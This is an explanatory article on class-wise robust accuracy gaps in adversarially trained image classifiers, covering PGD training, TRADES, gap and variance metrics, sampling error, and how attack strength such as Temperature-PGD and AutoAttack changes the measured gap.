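# Class-wise robust accuracy gaps in adversarially trained image classifiers

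## What class-wise robust accuracy is and how the gap is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make it output a wrong label. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures instead of, or alongside, the clean ones used in standard training. Papers usually report the result as two averages over the test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack of a specified type and strength.

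Class-wise robust accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly under attack, calculated separately for each label. An average over all labels can hide large differences between them. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on a dataset with equal numbers of car and cat images. Under attack, it classified 67% of the car images correctly but only 17% of the cat images.

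### Attacks and the perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a car. Most work on small images caps the change to each colour value separately, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. (An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one.) An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colours has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each value by up to 8 in either direction. Some papers write this budget as 0.031.

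The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack. It uses the loss L, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of L with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases it. This works well only if the loss is roughly linear for changes up to ε, and often it is not.

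Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the weights of the model and α the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of each change and discards its size, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. Π is the projection: it returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, so that it may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and has already reached 107. A step of 2 upwards gives 109, and the projection puts it back to 108. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends only on the loss with its sign flipped.)

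Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies only on gradients. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different perturbed images but at nearly the same loss, so any much more damaging perturbation would be hard to reach by following gradients. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 during training, and 20 steps for the hardest test. Later work used these settings as a template.

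### Two ways of training against the attack

PGD adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss on image x. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

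The second widely used method is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began from a piece of bookkeeping. Every image that a model gets wrong under attack was either wrong already or was right when clean and became wrong under the attack. So robust error is clean error plus boundary error, the name for the share of images that are correct but lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to push them over it. TRADES gives each part its own term:

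minimise over f: the average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum over |x′ − x| ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how far the model's output probabilities for the perturbed image x′ are from those for the clean image x. This term does not use the label y, so it penalises predictions that change under perturbation whether or not they were correct. At x′ = x, the distance and its gradient are both zero, so the algorithm adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step to give the attack a direction to move in.

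The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets the relative importance of the two terms. With a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Two models trained with TRADES can therefore have quite different robust and clean accuracies, depending on β.

Both objectives average over all images regardless of class, so a large improvement on one class can offset a loss on another. Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem to show that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, and it also provides an extreme example of this trade-off between classes. The images are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips between negative and positive at every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows every flip is perfect on clean points but fails on every point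 under attack, because every point lies within ε of a flip. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack, and this is the best robust accuracy available. Its accuracy is 100% on positives and 0% on negatives.

### Measuring the gap

Most measurements use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 1,000 test images each. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with 100 test images each. ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images, 50 per class.

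Write aᵢ for the robust accuracy of class i, C for the number of classes and ā for the plain average of the aᵢ. Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest aᵢ. The class-wise gap is the largest aᵢ minus the smallest, in percentage points. The class-wise variance is the mean squared distance from the average:

V = (1/C) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

The last two definitions follow *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), which calls the gap "maximum class-wise discrepancy". Variance is measured in squared percentage points, so it looks large next to the gap.

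An invented dataset with four equally large classes shows how the measures behave. All three models below have the same average robust accuracy.

| Model | Kettle | Ladder | Glove | Spoon | Average | Gap | Variance | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 45 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 212.5 | 30 |
| B | 56 | 52 | 48 | 44 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 44 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 400 | 30 |

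For model A, the distances from the average are 20, 5, −5 and −20. Their squares are 400, 25, 25 and 400, so the variance is their average, 212.5. Models A and B would tie on a leaderboard that ranks models by average robust accuracy, but an attacker who cares only about spoons succeeds on 70% of them with A and 56% with B. Models A and C have the same gap and the same worst class, and only the variance shows that C fails badly on two classes instead of one.

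Xu and colleagues point out that the split into clean error and boundary error also works within a single class. Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 95% on kettles and 75% on spoons, and a robust accuracy of 70% and 30%. Kettles then have 5 points of clean error and 25 of boundary error, and spoons have 25 and 45. Half of the 40-point gap in robust accuracy is already present on clean images, and the other half comes from spoons lying closer to the decision boundary.

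The gap means little without the average next to it. The standard-trained CIFAR-10 models of Xu and colleagues got every image in every class wrong under attack at 8/255, so their gap was zero even though they had no robust accuracy. The gap and the variance also shrink when every class's accuracy falls by the same proportion. If a stronger attack halved every accuracy of model A, the gap would fall from 40 to 20 percentage points and the variance from 212.5 to about 53. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, therefore divide the standard deviation by the average, a ratio that would stay at 0.29 for model A. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, use the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is also unchanged when every value is halved. Neither ratio has replaced the plain gap,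 probably because a difference in percentage points is easier to read.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measure robustness over a range of distances instead of at one fixed budget. For each class, *Fairness Through Robustness* plots the share of images that the model labels correctly and that lie farther than a distance τ from the decision boundary. At τ = 0 the curve is roughly the class's clean accuracy, and at τ = ε it is the robust accuracy for that budget, provided distance and budget use the same norm. A class whose curve drops at small τ is fragile, even if its clean accuracy is fine.

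### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An image is robust if no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify it. An attack tests only some of these perturbations. A successful one proves that the image is not robust, but if they all fail, the attack may have missed one that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore either exact or too high. Mądry and colleagues report a single CIFAR-10 model that scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

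Measured worst-class robust accuracy also cannot be lower than the true value, because the smallest of several overestimates cannot fall below the smallest true value. But a gap measured with a weak attack can be too small or too large. If the attack misses enough vulnerable spoon images to overstate robust accuracy on spoons by 5 points, and misses no kettles, the measured gap is 5 points too small. If it misses kettles and no spoons, the measured gap is too large. The direction of the error can't be determined from the measured gap alone.

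Some studies also compute a lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues do this with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a radius within which the prediction will not change. They use attacks for the upper bound, since the boundary can be no farther away than the nearest altered image that crossed it. Shah and colleagues compute a lower bound for each class without running any attack, using the margin between the model's confidence in the correct label and its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong label. Their scores are average distances on a scale from 0 to about 1.25, so they cannot be compared directly with accuracies. The guarantee also depends on how closely the generative model that supplies the sample images matches the real data. Most class-wise figures in the literature come from attacks.

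### Sampling error, and why more classes mean a larger gap

Each class accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test images. If the robust accuracy of a class in the long run is p, and the test set holds n independent images of it, the measured share scatters around p with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where 1,000 images give √(0.25/1000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. With 100 images it is 5 points, and with 50 it is 7. The difference between two such classes has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Authors sometimes test on a subset to save time. Tian and colleagues ran two of their slower attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images per class, which raises the standard error of each class from 1.6 points to 3.5. These standard errors reflect only the random selection of test images. Retraining the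 same network from a different random start adds variation that the formula leaves out.

Chance also inflates the gap, because the two classes compared are chosen for having the highest and lowest measured accuracies. If a model had a true robust accuracy of 50% on every class, its measured accuracies would still differ by chance, and the distance between the highest and lowest would tend to grow with the number of classes. The largest and smallest of 10 draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.1 standard deviations apart. The average distance is 5.0 for 100 draws and 6.5 for 1,000. Multiplying these distances by the standard errors gives the gap expected from chance alone. The ImageNet figure is slightly below the product because accuracy measured on 50 images only roughly follows a normal distribution.

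| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | Standard error at 50% | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 5 points | about 25 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 7 points | about 45 points |

Gaps from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. For a model with robust accuracy near 50%, a measured gap of 40 points would be very strong evidence of unequal robustness on CIFAR-10 but no evidence of it on ImageNet. Real differences between classes also tend to produce a larger gap when there are more classes, since a longer list is more likely to include a very easy class and a very hard one.

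Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming a bell curve. Their margin of error for a single class score shrinks with the square root of n and grows slowly with the number of classes, and the margin for the gap is twice as wide. For plain accuracy, at 95% confidence for all classes at once, the inequality gives a margin of 5.5 points per class on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 33 on ImageNet. These margins are wider than the standard errors because they hold even in the worst case.

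Chance is easier to correct for in the variance of the class accuracies. It adds roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is a class's robust accuracy and n is its number of test images. This is about 2.5 squared points on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet. The amount barely depends on the number of classes, so a reader can subtract it. For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report the average of the worst tenth of the classes instead of the single worst, which reduces the effect of chance somewhat. If all 100 classes had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the worst class would still measure about 12.5 points below the average, and the worst ten about 9 points below it.

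### Several discoveries at about the same time

Several groups found the phenomenon within a year of one another. In June 2020 Nanda and colleagues described "robustness bias", in which some parts of a dataset lie closer to the decision boundary than others. They compared classes as well as groups of people by race and gender, and believed they were the first to show such differences. Two preprints in October 2020 focused on adversarial training. Xu and colleagues named the disparity the "robust fairness" problem. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warned that an average alone can give a false sense of robustness. Unusually, they wrote down their questions and experimental protocol before adding the main experiments, though they already had some preliminary results. In 2021 Tian and colleagues studied six datasets and cited the Nanda and Benz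 papers as parallel and independent work. The groups used different code, different networks and partly different measures, so a shared programming error is unlikely to explain their findings.

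## The gap on CIFAR-10 under PGD training and TRADES

Xu and colleagues report clean and robust error rates on all ten classes for one model, a PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18) trained for 200 epochs with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. They measured robust error by attacking the test images with 20 steps of PGD at the same perturbation budget. The table shows these results as accuracies and lists the classes from most to least robust.

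| Class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 93.9 | 65.7 | 28.2 |
| Ship | 93.6 | 59.2 | 34.4 |
| Truck | 90.5 | 57.7 | 32.8 |
| Airplane | 88.3 | 55.1 | 33.2 |
| Horse | 90.2 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Frog | 87.4 | 48.5 | 38.9 |
| Dog | 73.1 | 33.6 | 39.5 |
| Bird | 76.7 | 31.6 | 45.1 |
| Deer | 79.2 | 25.3 | 53.9 |
| Cat | 65.2 | 17.3 | 47.9 |
| Average | 83.8 | 44.7 | 39.1 |

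On CIFAR-10, the class-wise gap is 48.4 points and the class-wise variance is 243 squared points, both far above what chance alone would produce.

Cats have the lowest robust accuracy, but without them the gap between the best and worst classes would still be 40.4 points. The classes fall into two groups, with 15 points between frog, the lowest of the upper six, and dog, the highest of the lower four. The upper group averages 56.5% and the lower group 27.0%. Some of the order within the lower group is uncertain. Dog and bird are 2 points apart, about one standard error of the difference, so a new set of test images could easily swap them. Cat's last place is more certain, since it trails deer by 8 points, more than four standard errors.

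Cats trail cars mostly because of clean error, and deer mostly because of boundary error. Of the 48.4-point gap between cars and cats, 28.7 points are clean error (compared with less than 10 under standard training) and 19.7 are boundary error. Deer are 40.4 points behind cars, but only 14.7 of those points are clean error. The model recognises clean deer better than clean dogs or birds, yet under attack it misclassifies 68% of the deer it had classified correctly, compared with 54% of the dogs and 30% of the cars. An evaluation based only on clean accuracy would therefore identify cats as a problem but probably miss deer.

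Some of these figures differ slightly between parts of the paper. Clean accuracy on cats is 65.2% in the ten-class table, 66.2% in a table that compares training methods, and 67.2% in the text. Robust accuracy on cats is 17.3% in both tables and 17.6% in the text. Robust accuracy on cars is 67% in the abstract and 65.7% in the ten-class table. Average robust accuracy is 43.6% in the text and the comparison table, but the ten rows above average 44.7%. The numbers may come from more than one training run or checkpoint, or some may be typos. The first decimal place is therefore not very reliable, but the differences are at most 2 points, which is too small to change the pattern.

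### TRADES beside PGD training

Tian and colleagues also report results for all ten classes under both training methods, using a much larger network. Their WideResNet-32-10 has 32 layers, each about ten times as wide as in a basic ResNet. The attack is again 20-step PGD, with a budget of 0.031 (7.9/255).

| Class | PGD training | TRADES | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | +9.0 |
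| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | −1.2 |
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | +4.0 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | +8.7 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | +7.4 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | +1.9 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | −1.3 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | +5.3 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | +3.9 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | +4.1 |
| Average | 52.1 | 56.3 | +4.2 |
| Gap | 46.3 | 51.2 | +4.9 |
| Variance | 224.3 | 263.6 | +39.3 |

The same four classes are again well below the other six, and robust accuracy is again highest for cars and lowest for cats. Deer do better here than in the smaller network, where they were 6 points behind birds. Under PGD training, average accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher than in the model of Xu and colleagues, and accuracy on cats is 8 points higher. But accuracy on cars is also higher, so the gap between cars and cats is about the same, at 46.3 points against 48.4.

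Compared with PGD training, TRADES raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points on cats, the worst class, and by 9.0 points on cars, so the gap widens. An attacker who targets cats succeeds on 70.6% of them with TRADES and 74.7% with PGD training, so TRADES is the better choice for anyone worried about cats. Someone who wants equal protection across classes would consider the wider gap a worse result.

Relative to the average, though, inequality hardly moves. The standard deviation of the class accuracies is 0.29 times the average for both models. TRADES raised the average by about 8% and the spread by about 8%, as if it had stretched the whole profile upwards. (The small losses on birds and trucks are within sampling error, so they are weak evidence that TRADES harms any class.)

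### How the penalty weight moves the worst class

Tian and colleagues set the TRADES weight β to 6. Xu and colleagues trained their PreAct-ResNet18 with two values of β. They report the average and worst-class results but not the best-class result, so the full gap can't be calculated for these models.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
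| PGD training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.4 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 15.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |

Raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES added 8.4 points to average robust accuracy and 7.1 points to the worst class, so the gap between them changed little, from 27.0 to 28.3 points. Worst-class robust accuracy under TRADES was 2 points lower than under PGD training at β = 1 and 5 points higher at β = 6.

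Clean accuracy fell less evenly, by 5.0 points on average and 7.9 for the worst class. If the worst class is cat on both measures, as it is in the ten-class table, subtraction gives its boundary error, which fell 15.0 points, from 53.5% to 38.5%. The average drop was 13.2 points, so the larger penalty stabilised predictions on cats at least as well as on other classes. Robust accuracy rose less for cats because the model misclassified more of them before any attack. This may be partly because the penalty is as low for a stable wrong prediction as for a stable right one.

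The weight can also shift robustness from one class to another. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own β, kept it at 6 for nine classes, and lowered it to 0.5 for dogs. Robust accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%, while on cats it rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, even though the β for cats had not changed. (They used a modified PGD attack slightly stronger than the ordinary one, so the starting figure for cats is lower.) The weaker penalty on dogs apparently let the boundary between the two classes move in the cats' favour. Together, the two changes lower the ten-class average by only 0.15 points, so a large shift in robustness between two similar classes can go unnoticed in a model's average robust accuracy.

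### ℓ2 training and randomized smoothing

All the results so far use an ℓ∞ limit. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, on colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and attacked with 20 PGD steps of size 0.1. They again found strong disparities between classes, which they show in a chart.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for nearly the same setting, with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. Its PGD-trained PreAct-ResNet18 had an average robust accuracy of 68.8% under 20-step PGD, and 43.5% on its worst class. Both numbers are far higher than in the ℓ∞ experiments because the allowed perturbations are smaller. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the limit here. The worst class is still 25 points below the average, about the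 same gap as under ℓ∞.

Shah and colleagues cover more models, though with certified scores instead of accuracies. They scored 17 publicly available CIFAR-10 models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. Cat had the lowest score in 13 models and dog in the other four. Automobile had the highest score in ten, horse in five and truck in two. In their full table, bird, cat, deer and dog had the four lowest scores in all 17 models. Several of the models share developers and training recipes, so the 17 results are not all independent. The scores also depend on how confident a model is in its predictions, which differs between models for reasons other than robustness. This affects comparisons between models more than rankings of classes within one model.

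Randomized smoothing, which certifies predictions by classifying many noisy copies of an image, can also serve as a defence. Xu and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 and measured the certified error on each class at several strengths. Cats and dogs had high error rates, with and without perturbation, and cars and ships had low ones.

Certification involves no attack, so its result cannot come from PGD being unusually good at finding perturbations for cats. But the certified lower bound might be looser for cats than for cars. Even so, both methods are unlikely to have erred in ways that produced the same ranking. Certifying the cars and attacking the cats in the same model would establish the minimum size of the gap.

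### Baselines from 2025

Papers on fairer training methods usually include ordinary PGD training and TRADES as baselines. These baseline results are useful replications because the researchers had no special interest in them, though they may have preferred that the baselines not look too good. The first replication came earlier, in a 2020 study by Benz and colleagues, which began with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training increased the differences between classes.

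Two papers from 2025 report both average and worst-class accuracy. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 for 100 epochs, with β = 6 for TRADES. Jin and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet18 for 200 epochs and also tested a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. Both papers use a perturbation budget of 8/255 and test against PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The number after "PGD" is the number of steps.

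| Training | Source | Model | Attack | Average | Worst class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD-100 | 49.6 | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 47.0 | 18.8 | 28.2 |
| PGD training | Jin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | AutoAttack | 47.4 | 12.9 | 34.5 |
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-100 | 48.8 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
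| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 47.5 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD-100 | 52.6 | 28.5 | 24.1 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 49.5 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | AutoAttack | 49.1 | 20.7 | 28.4 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-100 | 54.6 | 31.5 | 23.1 |
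| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.2 | 27.7 | 24.5 |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | 55.3 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.5 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

Neither paper's tables give the number of seeds (repeated training runs from different random starts) or the spread across runs for these rows, so each row is best read as a result from one trained model. The twelve rows cover seven models, because several rows share a model and differ only in the attack.

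The disparity replicates in every study. Including the ℓ∞ models of Xu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, the worst class is between 23 and 30 points below the average in every case but one, the PGD-trained model of Jin and colleagues, where it is 34.5 points below. The finding that cats are the worst class is also well supported. Zhi and colleagues report that a robust ResNet-18 has 21.2% accuracy on cats under 20-step PGD, close to the figures from 2021. The best class is a little less certain. In Zhi and colleagues' model it is ships, at 71.9%, 50.7 points above cats, whereas in the two earlier studies it was cars.

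All four groups that compared the methods also found that TRADES helps the worst class if β is large enough. For the same architecture and attack, that class's robust accuracy was 4 to 8 points higher with TRADES than with PGD training. The worst class gained more than the average in the models of Zhi and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues, about the same in the WideResNet of Tian and colleagues, and less in the network of Xu and colleagues. The finding that TRADES widens the gap between the best and worst classes therefore comes mainly from one pair of models. It can't be checked against the 2025 tables, which omit the best class.

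The exact accuracy of the worst class is the least stable figure. Three AutoAttack results can be matched between the two 2025 papers, if one ignores the small difference between ResNet-18 and PreAct-ResNet18:

| Training and model | Average: Zhi / Jin | Worst class: Zhi / Jin |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 18 layers | 47.0 / 47.4 | 18.8 / 12.9 |
| TRADES, 18 layers | 49.5 / 49.1 | 24.5 / 20.7 |
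| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2 / 52.5 | 27.7 / 23.2 |

The averages agree to within half a point, but the worst classes differ by 4 to 6 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the worst-class difference. For accuracies in this range, it would be under 2 points even if the two groups had used separate sets of 1,000 images, and they used the same test set.

Differences in training are a more likely cause. The 18-layer models differ in the number of epochs and in weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. Even on clean images, the two PGD-trained models have similar average accuracies (83.8% and 82.7%) but very different worst-class accuracies (65.4% and 55.8%). If cat is the worst class for both, the second model recognises far fewer cats, which is enough to explain its lower score under attack. The experiment with a separate weight for dogs suggests how the average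 could stay almost the same, since shifting the boundary between cats and dogs lowers accuracy on one class by roughly as much as it raises accuracy on the other.

The two groups' results differ by about as much as TRADES improves on PGD training. A 5-point difference in worst-class robust accuracy between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than the other, even when their average accuracies match.

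## How the attack and the training checkpoint change the measured gap

Most of the accuracies in the previous section come from PGD, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A stronger attack would change the gap if it lowered accuracy more for some classes than for others. Tian and colleagues tested this by running five attacks on the same trained WideResNets, all with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

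### Five attacks on the same model

Three of the five attacks, FGSM, 20-step PGD and C&W, need the gradients of the model under attack, and the other two do not need them. C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) replaces the usual loss with a hinge loss, which depends only on how far the correct class's score is ahead of the highest other score. For the transfer attack, Tian and colleagues ran PGD against a separate network with standard training and then tested the robust model on the altered images. The query-based attack uses only the model's outputs. It tries 300 random perturbations at a time and shifts its search towards the ones that work best.

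The table shows the results for the PGD-trained model, ordered from the weakest attack to the strongest. The last column is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average.

| Attack | Average | Automobile | Cat | Gap | Variance | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.2 | 87.7 | 68.3 | 19.4 | 56.1 | 0.09 |
| FGSM | 65.5 | 81.2 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 191.9 | 0.21 |
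| C&W | 57.1 | 79.5 | 37.7 | 41.8 | 212.5 | 0.26 |
| Query-based | 56.1 | 77.7 | 31.4 | 46.3 | 190.5 | 0.25 |
| PGD | 52.1 | 71.6 | 25.3 | 46.3 | 224.3 | 0.29 |

With the same model and budget, the gap under PGD is more than twice the gap under the transfer attack. Automobile is the best class and cat the worst under all five attacks. The same is true for TRADES and two other robust models in the study, for a total of 20 combinations of model and attack. Almost any attack will therefore identify the best and worst classes, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack.

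The differences in gap between the three strongest attacks mean little, because the gaps for C&W and the query-based attack were measured on 200 images per class and have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The transfer attack shows a small gap mainly because it rarely succeeds. The model's average accuracy under this attack is 80.2%, close to the 83.8% that the smaller PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Zhi and colleagues reached on clean images, so the result probably reflects clean error more than robustness. Testing only with transferred images would suggest that the model withstands attack on two thirds of cat images, but under PGD it classifies only a quarter of them correctly.

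### Why weak classes lose more

When the attack changes from FGSM to PGD, the PGD-trained model's accuracy falls by 16.2 points on cats and 9.6 on automobiles, so the gap between the two classes grows from 39.7 to 46.3 points. The gap also grows in the other three models, by 2 to 8 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that the additional successes of stronger gradient-based attacks are mostly on the vulnerable classes.

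In percentage points, this pattern is weaker than the comparison of cats and automobiles suggests. Frogs lose 16.5 points and ships 15.4, while dogs, one of the four weak classes, lose only 10.8. On average, the weak four lose 14.3 points and the other six 12.7. But the weak classes have lower accuracy under FGSM, so a given loss is a larger share of it. If PGD succeeds on every image that FGSM does, it also breaks 39% of the cats that survived FGSM, 32% of the deer and only 12% of the automobiles. Deer have the highest accuracy of the weak four under FGSM but only the third highest under PGD, which fits their large boundary error in the model of Xu and colleagues.

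The pattern is clearer between the transfer attack and the query-based one, where accuracy falls by an average of 30 points for the four weak classes and 20 for the rest.

Tian and colleagues' explanation is that many images of the weak classes lie close to a decision boundary. A stronger attack lowers measured accuracy only by breaking vulnerable images that the weaker attack missed. Most automobile images are too far from any boundary for either attack to succeed, so the stronger attack breaks few additional ones. Many of the cat and deer images that survive the weaker attack do have a boundary within the perturbation budget, and the stronger attack finds it.

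Models also tend to spread their probability over several classes when an image is near a boundary. To measure this, Tian and colleagues calculated the variance of the ten probabilities a model assigns to each image, then averaged it over the images in each class. The variance is 0 if every class gets 10% and 0.09 if one class gets 100%. In all the robust models, the animal classes had lower averages than the vehicle classes, with deer lowest and cats second lowest.

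### Temperature-PGD

Flat scores make an image harder for PGD to break, even though the boundary is near. The model gives each class k a score zₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pₖ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For an image of class y, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇L = Σ over k ≠ y of pₖ · (∇zₖ − ∇z_y)

Each term of the cross-entropy gradient is a direction that raises the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. If one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, PGD moves the image toward that class. If several share it, PGD follows a mixture of directions and may not reach any of their decision boundaries. In one example from Tian and colleagues, the model still ranked "cat" first for a photograph of a cat after 20 steps of PGD.

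Temperature-PGD, which Tian and colleagues propose, multiplies all scores by a constant 1/T before the softmax. Suppose the main rivals for a cat image are dog, frog and deer, with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. In ordinary PGD their relative weights are 39%, 32% and 29%. With 1/T = 5 they become 63%, 23% and 14%, and with 1/T = 50 dog gets more than 99.9%. The attack then pushes almost entirely towards "dog". (The constant also scales the length of the gradient, but PGD uses only its sign.)

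Tian and colleagues tried 1/T = 2, 5, 10 and 50 and reported the most effective value for each model. Their four models include one trained with MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images, and one that uses hypersphere embedding, which scales the network's features and class weights to a fixed length. The table shows accuracy under ordinary PGD, then under Temperature-PGD.

| Training | 1/T | Average | Cat | Deer | Gap |
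|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2 | 52.1 → 51.8 | 25.3 → 25.2 | 36.7 → 33.9 | 46.3 → 46.8 |
| TRADES | 5 | 56.3 → 54.6 | 29.4 → 26.2 | 40.6 → 35.6 | 51.2 → 53.8 |
| MART | 5 | 58.2 → 54.3 | 35.4 → 26.3 | 37.7 → 27.5 | 42.6 → 50.8 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 50 | 60.7 → 50.4 | 34.5 → 17.6 | 47.9 → 23.0 | 44.8 → 54.1 |

The PGD-trained model's robust accuracy hardly changes under Temperature-PGD because its confidence scores are already steep. The model with hypersphere embedding has the flattest scores and loses the most accuracy, with drops of 10.3 points on average, 24.9 on deer, 16.9 on cats and 7.5 on automobiles. Its average robust accuracy falls from the highest of the four models under ordinary PGD to the lowest under Temperature-PGD.

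The attack also changes which model has the smallest gap, from MART under PGD to PGD training under Temperature-PGD. Under PGD, MART and hypersphere embedding both seemed about 10 points more robust on cats than PGD training. Under Temperature-PGD, MART leads by 1 point and hypersphere embedding trails by 8. TRADES's lead over PGD training on cats also shrinks from 4 points to 1, so most of the advantage it showed in the previous section came from the attack.

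### AutoAttack on ordinary PGD-trained and TRADES models

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four component attacks. One of them uses a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant, which removes part of the weakness that Temperature-PGD exploits. Another is query-based and needs no gradients.

Several papers report results for the same model under both PGD and AutoAttack. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD for up to 200 epochs. In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) used TRADES as their baseline on a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10. The table also includes the models of Zhi and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues. Its last two columns show how many points higher the result was under PGD than under AutoAttack.

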